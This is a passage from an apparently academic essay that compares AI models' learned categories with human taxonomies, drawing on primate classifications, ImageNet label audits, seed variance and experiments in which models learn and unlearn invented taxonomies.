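| System 3 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary tree distance between Systems 1 and 3 is more than twice that between Systems 1 and 2. We can answer our question only from the last two columns. Rees and colleagues note that their comparison of sample members is essentially a method from research on conflicts between evolutionary trees, so the tools for the stricter count already exist.

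### How often human classifications cross

It would help to know how often two human classifications cross before we read much into a crossing between a model's categories and people's. The best evidence comes from biology. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) compares the primate classifications in two editions of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference work. The zoologist Colin Groves wrote both. The 1993 version has 317 groups, from the whole order down to single species, and the 2005 version has 483.

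This makes 153,111 pairs, too many to judge by hand. The researchers decided 402 relations themselves, mostly between species. A program then worked out the rest by assuming that no group is empty, that groups directly under the same parent share no members, and that a parent contains nothing beyond its children.

| Relation of the 2005 group to the 1993 group | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Equal | 283 |
| Contains it | 2,053 |
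| Is contained in it | 1,649 |
| Disjoint | 149,077 |
| Crosses it | 49 |

Of the 4,034 pairs that share any members, 49 cross, or about 1.2%. Those 49 are only 0.03% of all pairs, but that figure is misleadingly low because nearly all pairs, such as "gorilla" and "ring-tailed lemur", share no members and so could not cross.

The two classifications conflict most clearly over Cebidae, a family of South and Central American monkeys. The 1993 classification includes spider monkeys and howler monkeys in the family but not marmosets. The 2005 one includes marmosets and places spider and howler monkeys in a family of their own. Capuchins belong to Cebidae in both. Someone who matched the classifications by name would have treated these two different groups as the same. Franz and colleagues found that nearly one in three names was unreliable, either because the same name stood for different groups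 or because the same group had different names.

But at least 16 of the 49 crossings have a less interesting cause. Twenty-four species in the 2005 classification are based on specimens that were not available in 1993, and the researchers treated these species as lying outside every 1993 group, even "Primates". Any larger 2005 group that contains both old and new species therefore crosses the 1993 "Primates", unless it contains all the species in "Primates", because each group has species the other lacks.

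Hardly anyone would say that each newly discovered mouse lemur changed what Groves meant by "primate". Franz and colleagues think Groves would probably have called these animals primates in 1993 too, and they point out that the two "Primates" groups would be equal if they were defined by anatomical features. When we compare models, we can avoid the problem by running the older model on the new items, which we can't do with a book printed in 1993.

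The mouse lemurs also show that one disagreement can produce several crossings. The genus *Microcebus* lost one species between the two editions and gained some newly discovered ones, so its two versions cross. The new species also make the 2005 genus cross the 1993 family above it. A count of crossing pairs therefore tends to be higher in a deep hierarchy than in a shallow one, even if the two systems disagree about the same animals. It helps to also report how many items cause the crossings.

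Rees and colleagues applied their program to two current lists of all mammals, the Mammal Diversity Database and the Catalogue of Life. As samples, they used 13,649 type specimens, the individual animals to which scientific names are officially attached. The comparison took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Among species, they found 5,175 equal pairs, 832 pairs in which one species contains the other, and 122 crossings, about 2% of the pairs that share members. In one crossing, the Catalogue lists the vole *Microtus levis* as a species. The database puts that name under the common vole, *Microtus arvalis*, but puts the other names the Catalogue lists under *levis* into a third species.

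Biologists use these lists at the same time and move data between them, though with some difficulty. If a model's kinds crossed ours in 1% or 2% of the pairs that share members, its taxonomy would, by this measure, differ from ours no more than one list of mammals differs from another. The comparison is rough because the primate figure covers every level of the hierarchy, while the mammal figure covers only species.

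### Educational categories rebuilt from text

No comparison of a model's categories with people's seems to have produced a table of the five relations like the one for primates. But several studies have compared the two in other ways, and their published figures sometimes let us work out a little more than the studies report.

*Embedding-Based Educational Taxonomies* (Karbasi, Karbasi and Pottie, 2026) used maths questions from ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Experts had labelled each question with the skill it practises. The researchers ignored these labels, ran the text of each question through OpenAI's embedding models, and grouped the representations by k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

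| Dataset | Skills | Induced categories | Homogeneity | Completeness | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 162 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.717 | 0.888 | 0.406 |
| 2017 | 68 | 100 | 0.681 | 0.509 | 0.530 | 0.266 |

The researchers also show that questions from a single large skill category often fall into several induced categories. This could be simple refinement, as in System 3, but to know that we would have to check whether those induced categories also contain questions from other skills. The homogeneity and completeness scores are all below 1, so we can't tell from them.

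The last two columns, purity and inverse purity, are more informative. Purity is the share of questions that carry the most common skill label in their induced category. Inverse purity is the share that fall in the most common induced category for their skill label. If no categories crossed, then whenever a skill category and an induced category shared questions, one would contain the other. Every question would then count towards at least one of the two scores, so the scores would add up to at least 1.

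For 2017 the scores add up to only 0.796, so at least 20% of the questions, or about 130 of the 638, must lie where an original category and an induced one cross. (The scores are averages over two embedding models, so the 130 is an average too.) All the crossings that the scores reveal could come from the largest original category in that dataset, "noskill", which is a placeholder for 142 questions with no assigned skill. A placeholder isn't a kind, so the scores don't yet prove that any kinds cross. We would need to remove those questions and repeat the calculation.

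For 2012 the sum is 1.294, which does not settle whether any categories cross. About 11% of the questions do not have the most common label in their induced category. If no categories crossed, all of these questions would have to belong to smaller skills that fall entirely within one induced category, which is possible but would be surprising. The scores also depend heavily on how many categories the researchers ask for. With 50 categories instead of 300, average homogeneity in the 2012 data falls from 0.922 to 0.725 and average completeness rises from 0.710 to 0.821.

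A full table of skills against induced categories would answer the question for both datasets. The study includes only part of one, with the 25 largest skills and the three induced categories that hold most of each. The researchers have published their code, so anyone with access to the questions could produce the rest.

The study also tests whether the induced categories support predictions. The researchers trained a program to predict students' answers from their earlier answers and the category of each question. They scored it by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using the best induced categories instead of the experts' skills raised the score from 0.737 to 0.784 for 2012 and from 0.713 to 0.740 for 2017.

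This is some evidence that the induced categories are projectable, since what a student does on one question carries over to others in the same category. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of 96 sets of categories by its score on the test data and did not try random categories of the same sizes. Small categories may also help simply by identifying the question to the program.

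### Label trees redrawn by language models

Golde and colleagues gave three of Anthropic's older Claude models an entire tree of labels and asked them to improve it. The models could rename, move or merge labels and insert new levels, but could not add labels at the bottom. The researchers then trained a smaller model, DistilBERT, to classify texts with the old and new trees. It did slightly better with the new ones. On book descriptions, for instance, its F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, rose from 0.583 to 0.612.

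Only some of these changes would produce crossings. Suppose a model inserts "artificial intelligence" between "computer science" and "machine learning". This is a refinement, because "computer science" keeps the same members. If the model instead moves "robotics" from "mechanical engineering" to "computer science", the new "computer science" crosses the old "mechanical engineering", because both contain robotics and each has other fields that the other lacks. Merging two labels doesn't produce a crossing by itself, since the merged label contains both old ones.

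The study's published counts do not show whether the rearranged categories cross the original ones or only refine them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet "rearranged" 138 labels in a dataset that sorts scientific papers into 145 narrow fields, but only two or three in the book categories. Even the 138 may not be crossings, because the published pseudocode counts a path in the tree that has become longer as renamed or rearranged if its endpoints differ. Inserting a level and rewording the broad label at the top might be enough, even if exactly the same fields stayed together.

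The data needed to settle this must exist, because the procedure has Claude return a file listing every label's old and new paths. With that file, we could treat the bottom labels as items and compare each old group with each new one. The researchers generated three new trees with each model, so we could also check whether each model's trees cross one another as often as they cross the human tree.

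It is less clear whose categories the new trees represent. Golde and colleagues wanted trees that suit the way language models represent labels, and they report that the new trees better match the classifier's typical confusions. But they also found that parent and child labels were easier to match in the classifier's representations under the human trees. Moreover, Claude proposed the new trees, but a different model, DistilBERT, used them. I would treat a redrawn tree as an answer to "how would you organise these labels?", which may differ from the hierarchy either model uses when classifying text.

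### Language-model clusters and everyday categories

The study closest to our question is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which examines ordinary categories such as furniture, birds and fruit. The researchers collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology experiments of the 1970s. They took the representations of these items from more than 40 language models and grouped them by k-means, setting the number of clusters equal to the number of human categories.

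They report agreement mainly as adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's place in one grouping helps predict its place in the other. Like the adjusted Rand index, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The models' initial representations averaged about 0.45, and the representations at their best stage averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size.

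These scores alone don't establish whether the models' clusters cross human categories or refine them, but crossings are very likely. There are as many clusters as human categories, so a model that splits one category without crossing any must merge others whole. It is very unlikely that dozens of models all did this. But we can't tell which categories cross, or how many. The higher figure also comes from choosing, for each model, the stage that agrees best with people, which makes the models look more human than a stage chosen in advance would.

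We could count the crossings from a table showing which cluster each item is in. The human data are public, so making one should be fairly easy. But we would have to be careful about what people count as a member. In the experiments, people rated how good an example of a category each item was, and the lists include some very poor examples, such as "bat" under "bird". A model that puts bats with the mammals would seem to cross the human category "bird", although it agrees with what most people believe about bats.

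One of the three experiments, by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, also recorded how certain people were that an item belongs to a category, so its 449 items in 18 categories are the best place to begin. We could keep only the items that people confidently accept or reject, as with the two cut-offs for models. We would need a separate way to measure the models' confidence, because closeness to the category's name is not a suitable measure. Shani and colleagues found that how close a model places "robin" or "penguin" to "bird" correlates only weakly with how good an example people think it is, below 0.2 for most models.

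## Ruling out error, ambiguity and change of context

Two kinds can partly overlap in a table even when the systems they come from do not conflict. It makes sense to check the simplest causes of the overlap first, because they can be mistaken for the others. A wrong label, for example, can make an ordinary picture look like a borderline case.

| Possible cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or duplicate labels | The same few labels keep appearing in the crossings | Look at the items, correct the labels and merge duplicates |
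| Luck in training | Copies of one model disagree about the same items | Train several copies of each model |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Similar items scatter over unrelated kinds | Test more items of the same sort |
| Borderline cases | The items divide people and other models too | Give everyone a clearer rule |
| A word with two senses | The members form two unrelated groups | Use a separate phrase for each sense |
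| Change of context | The model's answers change with the wording | Ask in several ways |

### Wrong and duplicate labels

Many image classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually test them on its validation set of 50,000 photographs, whose labels several teams have audited. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the early audits. About 57% of the photographs had been checked by more than one team, but the teams' labels all matched for only 33% of the set.

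In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier audits had put the share needing more than one label at 11% to 22%.

Some of ImageNet's classes are duplicates, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", terms that people now use interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with class names, on ImageNet's training photographs.

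| ImageNet label | OpenCLIP: laptop | OpenCLIP: notebook | OpenCLIP: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

Each of ImageNet's two classes, laptop and notebook, partly overlaps each of OpenCLIP's. If we merge the two names, both systems put over 80% of the photographs in the same kind, and the apparent disagreement over laptops and notebooks disappears. Kisel and colleagues list 151 problem classes in 48 groups, including near-synonyms, classes that contain other classes, and things that usually appear together.

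Bad labels can also produce a confident, stable crossing. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class is meant for striped domestic cats, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of its training photographs show tigers. A classifier that learned this class faithfully would have a kind that crosses "tiger", because it would include domestic cats and some tigers but leave out other tigers. Every copy of the classifier would learn the same mixture, so finding the mistake requires looking at the photographs rather than training more copies.

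This matters most for odd cases, which we need in order to find crossings like the one the platypus causes. Researchers build some test sets from pictures that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the pictures in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label, but finds no measurable excess of wrong labels in another, ImageNet-A.

### Luck in training

Two networks with the same design and training data can disagree, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in a random order. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens in four collections of photographs.

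| Collection | Accuracy | Copies disagree, all pictures | Correctly classified pictures | Misclassified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

Most of the disagreement on ImageNet comes from pictures that the models get wrong. These are 24% of the total, and the models disagree on 44.8% of them, which accounts for about 10.8 of the 15.2 percentage points of overall disagreement. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave every copy the same starting weights and order of examples. Copies trained on graphics processors still disagreed on 3.7% of the pictures, because the hardware does not do the calculations in exactly the same way each time.

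These baselines are probably too high for current classifiers. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that larger models disagree less when the extra size makes them more accurate. The best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested is right about 91% of the time. Two such classifiers agree whenever both are right, so they can disagree on at most 18% of the pictures (9% + 9%).

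For language models, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared training runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes and found the results largely stable. But models with similar overall scores can still differ on individual items. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found significant differences of this kind in language models fine-tuned for particular tasks.

The baseline also depends on the test items. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), the share of changed labels varied by up to 5.6 percentage points with the choice of test examples, so we should compare copies on the same items we use to compare the two models. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Asking it the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute because this only measures the variation within one copy.

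### Unfamiliar inputs

Many classifiers must choose a label even for a picture unlike anything in their training data. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet classifiers microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns, although ImageNet has no class for either.

The classifiers scattered these pictures over many unrelated labels. The most common label covered only 12% to 22% of the pictures of each sort, and the top five together covered 37% to 63%. For cats, dogs and cars, the top five covered 89% to 99%, after the researchers had grouped breeds together and car types together.

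Two classifiers that scatter rangoli like this will produce many crossings, but neither has put rangoli in any particular kind. But we shouldn't dismiss a case just because it is unfamiliar, since the platypus was unfamiliar to European naturalists too. If one classifier puts nearly every platypus with the ducks and the other puts nearly every one with the beavers, we should test the crossing further.

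### Borderline cases

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. "Tall" is vague, because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. "Harmful" is ambiguous, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague kind produces crossings when two systems set its boundary in slightly different places.

Borderline items usually divide people as well as models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people and 13 language models sort texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched one person's answer about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, but 66% of the time when they didn't. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the instructions on texts that divided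 people.

For one of these studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer rule with guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, but two small older ones agreed less.

In this check, a clear enough rule could also hide a real clash. If we told a Ptolemaic astronomer to count only bodies that circle the Sun as planets, they could follow the rule without changing their astronomy. The new rule should therefore settle the doubtful cases without changing those already classified confidently.

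Low agreement between raters doesn't always mean a category is vague. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used an automated judge to sort the reasoning failures of language models. Other raters largely agreed with the judge on which answers were wrong, but hardly at all on which failures belonged to a particular category. A second round of human ratings showed that people could apply the category consistently to clear cases, so the fault was in how the judge applied it.

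### Blurred boundaries and different boundaries

Ponde and colleagues also examined categories in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large. They chose three pairs of text categories, which they expected people to find progressively harder to separate, and took 100 sentences for each category. They computed one representation per sentence from each model's last layer, then divided the distance between the two categories by the average distance within a category. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

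They also compared how the sentences in each category spread out around their average, since two groups can have the same average but spread out differently around it. A score of 0 on this measure means the two spreads are identical.

| Pair | Distance ratio, GPT-OSS / BERT | Difference in spread, GPT-OSS / BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 |
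| Hateful and other election tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 |

The two academic pairs are clearly separate. For the tweets, the ratio falls almost to 1 in both models. Randomly shuffling the tweets' labels produced a difference in spread at least as large as the observed one 2.5% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 13% for BERT-large. Adding an instruction to classify each tweet by whether it is hate speech did not separate the groups.

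The results don't quite show the steady decline that the researchers describe, because BERT's ratio is slightly higher for the second pair than for the first. The study is also small, and the researchers call their findings indicative rather than conclusive.

For our purposes, the study's main limitation is that it can't distinguish a blurred boundary from a different one. Suppose a model places tweets on a line from 0 to 10. If it spreads both hateful and other tweets evenly along the line, the average distance between two tweets is about 3.3, whether or not they have the same label, so the ratio is 1 and the model has no boundary.

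Now suppose instead that the model puts all tweets about one candidate at 0 and all tweets about the other at 10, and that each candidate is the subject of half the hateful tweets and half the non-hateful ones. The average distance is 5 both within and between the human categories, so the ratio is again 1. This time the model has a sharp boundary, but it cuts across the human one. To tell these cases apart, we would have to group the tweets without using the human labels and see whether the same clear groups appear in several copies of the model.

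### Words with two senses

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If a system merged them, its kind "crane" would cross "bird". The bird called a crane would belong to both kinds, a construction crane only to "crane", and a robin only to "bird". Separating the two senses removes the crossing.

Renaming a class can greatly affect a model that relies on names. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP recognised none of the horses in ImageNet's "sorrel" class under that name, which can also mean a plant, but recognised 98% of them under the name "common sorrel horse".

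Very fine distinctions between senses are a poor basis for comparison because experts often disagree about them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that agreement between experts was 0.60 for fine senses and 0.81 for coarser ones. Agreement between the models and the experts was 0.55 for fine senses and 0.81 for coarser ones.

Ambiguity doesn't explain away Kuhn's own example, even though "planet" meant different things to Ptolemy and Copernicus. If we separate the meanings by using "planet-P" and "planet-C", each kind keeps the same members, so the two kinds still cross.

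### Changes of wording and context

A model may sort animals by habitat in one conversation and by anatomy in another. If we combined the answers, we would find crossings that don't exist in either conversation. We therefore need to know how much a model's answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

Language models' answers still vary somewhat even when the question contains the answer. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models over 60 million questions such as whether "apple" is in a list of four fruits. The models were right 94.7% to 99.9% of the time, but some answers changed when the researchers listed the same words in a different order.

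Answers can vary more when the categories are real ones. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, while rearranging the clauses gave results that differed from other versions by 8 to 28 points. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared ratings of how likely the same events were in two experiments, and only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning gave the same rating more than 80% of the time for both typical and untypical events. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that instructions with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how often a rewording changed the answers.

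A model's answer to one question can also affect its answer to the next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, had 22 models answer pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". The experiment fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured the effect on the second. In 21 models, the probability of answering "yes" to the second question changed by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, and in the other it changed by 71.

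The effect can even reverse when the instructions change. In one of Armstrong's models, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction for only 12% of pairs when the instructions described a survey respondent, but for 81% when they described a helpful assistant.

We should therefore ask each question in a new conversation, use several wordings, and compare each model with itself before comparing it with another. If the kinds a model uses in one conversation cross those it uses in another as often as they cross the other model's kinds, we have no evidence that the two models clash.

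### From a count to a verdict

Suppose models A and B each sort 100 photographs of sea animals into fish and other animals. They label 6 photographs differently. A labels 4 of these as fish and B labels the other 2 as fish, so their "fish" kinds cross. A second copy of A, trained from different starting weights, labels 5 photographs differently from the first.

The difference between 6 and 5 disagreements is too small to mean much. If the true rate of disagreement were 5%, we would still find 6 or more disagreements in 100 photographs about 38% of the time. The six photographs are also hard to classify. They all show dim shapes in murky water, the two copies of A disagree about four of them, and both A and B give each a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of being a fish. We have therefore found no clash.

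A larger sample alone would not change this conclusion. With 10,000 photographs, 600 disagreements against a baseline of 500 would be hard to attribute to chance. But if the 100 extra disagreements were also over murky photographs, they would show only that the two models handle murky photographs differently.

Now suppose we replace every photograph that either model is unsure about with a clear one, so that we still have 100. The models still disagree about 6. Three show dolphins, which only A calls fish, and three show eels, which only B calls fish. Dolphins lie near the centre of A's fish cluster, and eels lie near the centre of B's. We have also checked that nobody labelled dolphins as fish, or eels as something else, in the training data.

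We train five copies of each model. For each dolphin, all five copies of A answer "fish" and all five copies of B answer "not a fish". There are 252 ways to choose five copies out of ten, so if the answers depended only on luck in training, the chance that the five "fish" answers all came from A's copies would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

Finally, we tell both models that trout have an invented hormone and measure how much this raises the probability they assign to dolphins and eels having it.

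| Model | Rise for dolphins | Rise for eels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Rewording the question changes these figures by at most 0.10, so wording can't explain the gaps of 0.35. Each model extends the new property to the animals it groups under the kind, and the two make opposite predictions about dolphins and eels.

Only this second pattern resembles the dispute over the planets. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers classified the Sun, the Moon and the Earth differently, but not because they had a poor view of them. Astronomers on each side agreed on their classification, and it affected how they expected the bodies to move. In the murky photographs, A and B may have much the same kind "fish" and apply it unreliably, so clearer pictures would probably settle most of the disagreements, but the pictures of the dolphins and eels are already clear.

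A is wrong to group dolphins with fish, but this isn't an ordinary labelling mistake. Ptolemy was also wrong about Mars, and his error affected what he expected of a whole kind. A model that mislabels one dim shape is wrong only about that picture.

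## Testing whether a clashing kind can be added or forces a redesign

If a pair of kinds has passed every check so far, as "fish" did in the two models that disagreed about dolphins and eels, we can try to teach one model the other's kind. On Kuhn's account, the model cannot add that kind without changing its own kinds. Kuhn came to define a scientific revolution as a change to part of the taxonomy, which ordinary research leaves alone.

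We measure what the model predicts about members of its old kinds, teach it the foreign kind, and then measure its predictions about members of both. If the old predictions stay the same and the model can also use membership in the new kind to make predictions, it has added the kind. If it can do this only after the old predictions have changed, it has redesigned part of its taxonomy. The model might also learn to list the new kind's members without using their membership to predict anything in particular about them, like a Copernican who has memorised Ptolemy's seven planets.

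Almost any further training disturbs what a network already knows. Damage to the old kinds is therefore little evidence that a new kind forced a redesign, unless it is greater than the damage from learning a kind that crosses none of them. Nobody seems to have made exactly this comparison, but one study taught language models one taxonomy and then another that crossed it.

### Planting a taxonomy

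Sobotka and colleagues invented eight things with meaningless names, such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a tree of two halves, each made up of two pairs. The training text stated only which thing had which property and never mentioned the groups. Each group, including the whole set of eight, had two properties that all its members shared.

| Smallest group containing both things | Number of such pairs of things | Properties they share |
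|---|---|---|
| A pair | 4 | 6 |
| A half | 8 | 4 |
| The whole set | 16 | 2 |

The researchers resumed training Pythia and OLMo 2 models from partway through their original training. For 5,000 steps they mixed in sentences about the eight things, which made up about 2–4% of the text.

They also gave one thing, say the bisder, a property that no sentence gave to its partner, the ruper. Each of the six things outside this pair had a property of its own too. The researchers then measured how probable the model found it that the ruper had the bisder's property (induction within the category), and that it had each of the other six (induction across categories). Their main score, the induction advantage, is

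ln(probability of the partner's property) − average of ln(probability of each outside property).

If the model gave the partner's property a probability of 0.08 and each outside property 0.02, the advantage would be ln 0.08 − ln 0.02, or about 1.39. The researchers averaged the advantage over 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which did not occur in the invented training sentences.

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, induction within the category rose well above induction across categories. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so the names alone did not cause it. In Pythia 160M, the difference persisted with much larger training batches, where the invented sentences made up only about 0.1% of the text.

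The researchers then clustered the models' representations of the eight names. Their method always produces a balanced tree, so only the way it groups the names is informative. Eight names can form 315 different balanced trees (105 ways to make four pairs, times 3 ways to pair the pairs). The method found exactly the right one for OLMo 2 1B and a nearly right one for Pythia 160M. Neither model's representations gave the right tree before the new training.

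Models that had been through more ordinary training learned to generalise along the tree more strongly. Given the same invented sentences, larger models generalised this way less than smaller ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping the things, and the larger Pythia models did memorise faster. But the models also differed in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, because each kept the rate from its original run. Larger models might also generalise better if they received more examples.

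This result matters for our test because a large model might learn a foreign kind as a list of separate facts. If we measured only recall, the kind would seem to have been added without a redesign, so we also need to measure induction.

### Regrouping the same things

In the conflict experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one taxonomy and then on a second that grouped the same eight items differently. Suppose the first taxonomy pairs item 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} then cross, because they share only item 1. If the second taxonomy separates all the old partners, each of the four old pairs crosses two new ones, so eight of the 16 combinations of old and new pairs cross.

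Once training on the second taxonomy began, the models gradually stopped generalising along the first. They also ended up with a smaller induction advantage on the second taxonomy than models that had skipped the first, although both trained on the second for the same number of steps. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models retain traces of their earlier categories, which the new training has to counteract.

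The loss of the first taxonomy seems to fit Kuhn's prediction but is weak evidence for it. In a separate run, the researchers removed the sentences about the eight things after 5,000 steps and continued training on ordinary text alone. Both the memorised facts and the grouping faded within a few hundred steps. The conflict experiment also removed the sentences about the first taxonomy, so the models would probably have lost it even if the second taxonomy had been about something else. To show that the clash contributed, we would need evidence that the old grouping fades faster when a crossing taxonomy replaces it than when nothing does.

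The poorer learning of the second taxonomy is better evidence, since fading alone does not explain it. But the comparison models had no first phase, so the difference could come from the clash or from having already learned something else about the same eight names, whether or not it clashed.

It is also unclear how much the two taxonomies compete. The second used new shared properties, and nothing in the description of the experiment suggests that these contradicted the old ones. A bisder could have both sets of properties, just as bismuth can be both a metal and a member of column 5A. The taxonomies do conflict when a new property is learned, because it should spread to the old partner under the first taxonomy and to the new partner under the second. This conflict is milder than the one over Mars, which cannot travel around both the Earth and the Sun.

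### The missing control

To separate the effect of a clash from the effect of earlier training itself, we need models whose first phase was just as long but didn't teach categories that cut across those in the second taxonomy. There are several ways to train such models, and it would be worth trying more than one.

| First phase | What it adds to the comparison | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The starting point | Yes |
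| A taxonomy that crosses the second | A clash, plus any cost of earlier training | Yes |
| The same groups as the second, with different properties | Earlier training that fits | No |
| Facts about the same things, with no shared properties | Earlier training that neither fits nor clashes | No |
| A taxonomy of eight other things | Earlier training on a tree, but not on these names | No |

Suppose the induction advantage on the second taxonomy is 2.0 with no first training phase and 1.2 after training on a crossing taxonomy. If it is also 1.2 after training on unrelated facts about the same things, the crossing did not reduce the advantage further. If it is 1.9 after the unrelated facts, the crossing accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8 drop.

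Comparing a crossing first taxonomy only with a compatible one could overstate the harm, because the compatible one may help. If it raised the advantage to 2.4, the gap between the two would be 1.2, but 0.5 of that would be help from the right grouping and only 0.7 would be harm from the wrong one.

Research on image classifiers suggests that learning broad classes first helps a network learn compatible, finer ones. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, trained a network to sort photographs of living things into 123 broad classes and then into 810 species. It identified the species with 73.64% accuracy, compared with 65.40% for a network that started from scratch. The first network had also seen twice as many photographs, though, so we can't credit the whole gain to the compatible classes.

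Training on a nearly compatible taxonomy may disrupt earlier learning more than training on an unrelated one. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people and networks one task, then a second, and retested them on the first. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) describes the task as learning where six plants belong on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two seasons. When the second task resembled the first, both people and networks learned it more easily but did worse on the retest. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, a network suffered interference when two tasks relied on similar but not identical dimensions, while identical dimensions let it learn tasks of the same structure faster. A crossing taxonomy might therefore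 do damage simply because it resembles the old one, so the controls should include taxonomies that resemble the old one to different degrees.

The closest experiment to the missing control uses separate facts instead of kinds. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained older GPT models on 2,000 facts and then added 1,000 others. When the added facts contradicted nothing, GPT-2 small still got about 93% of the original 2,000 right after ordinary training. When new facts contradicted some that the model had learned after the original 2,000, accuracy on the original 2,000 fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Training the model fully on contradictory facts also took twice as many passes through the data.

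This supports the idea that conflict itself causes damage. But some of the damage may come from the longer training, or from the extra round of new facts the models learned before the contradictions. More importantly, the 2,000 facts were unrelated to the contradictions. Kuhn expected a redesign to be local, as when zoologists changed what they meant by "mammal" without changing the names of the metals. Forgetting unrelated facts is therefore a sign of damage rather than of a redesigned taxonomy. To distinguish the two, we should measure kinds far from the crossing as well as those involved in it.

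The test closest to Kuhn's prediction would add the second taxonomy to the training text while keeping the sentences about the first, so that the old grouping could not fade for lack of data. If models end up generalising along both groupings, each for its own sort of property, the second taxonomy was added to the first. This seems quite possible for taxonomies that do not compete, since Saxe and colleagues showed that simple networks can learn distinctions that cut across each other. A more interesting test would give the two taxonomies properties that exclude each other, such as sleeping only by day and sleeping only by night. A control group of models would receive the same amount of text about a compatible second taxonomy.

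### Lost or only hidden

A model may still contain an old grouping that no longer affects its answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. Recall of one of the old sets collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again. Recall then declined again, more slowly, and did not recover.

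This happens because the new training first moves all the old representations in the same direction, which hides the old facts but hardly changes how the representations are arranged relative to one another. Suppose two representations are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds 10 to both coordinates of each. They are now at (11, 10) and (10, 11), still about 1.41 apart. But the cosine of the angle between them has risen from 0 to about 0.995, so a measure based on angles would treat them as nearly identical.

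Sobotka and colleagues used such a measure to recover their tree. Before concluding that an old taxonomy is gone, we should subtract the average representation and cluster again. We could also retrain the model briefly on the old shared properties of four of the eight things. If the old pairs also return among the other four, the model had kept the old grouping even though clustering didn't show it.

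### The prompt as a second lexicon

Kuhn's bilingual keeps two clashing taxonomies apart by remembering which community the conversation belongs to. Language models can do something similar with a prompt.

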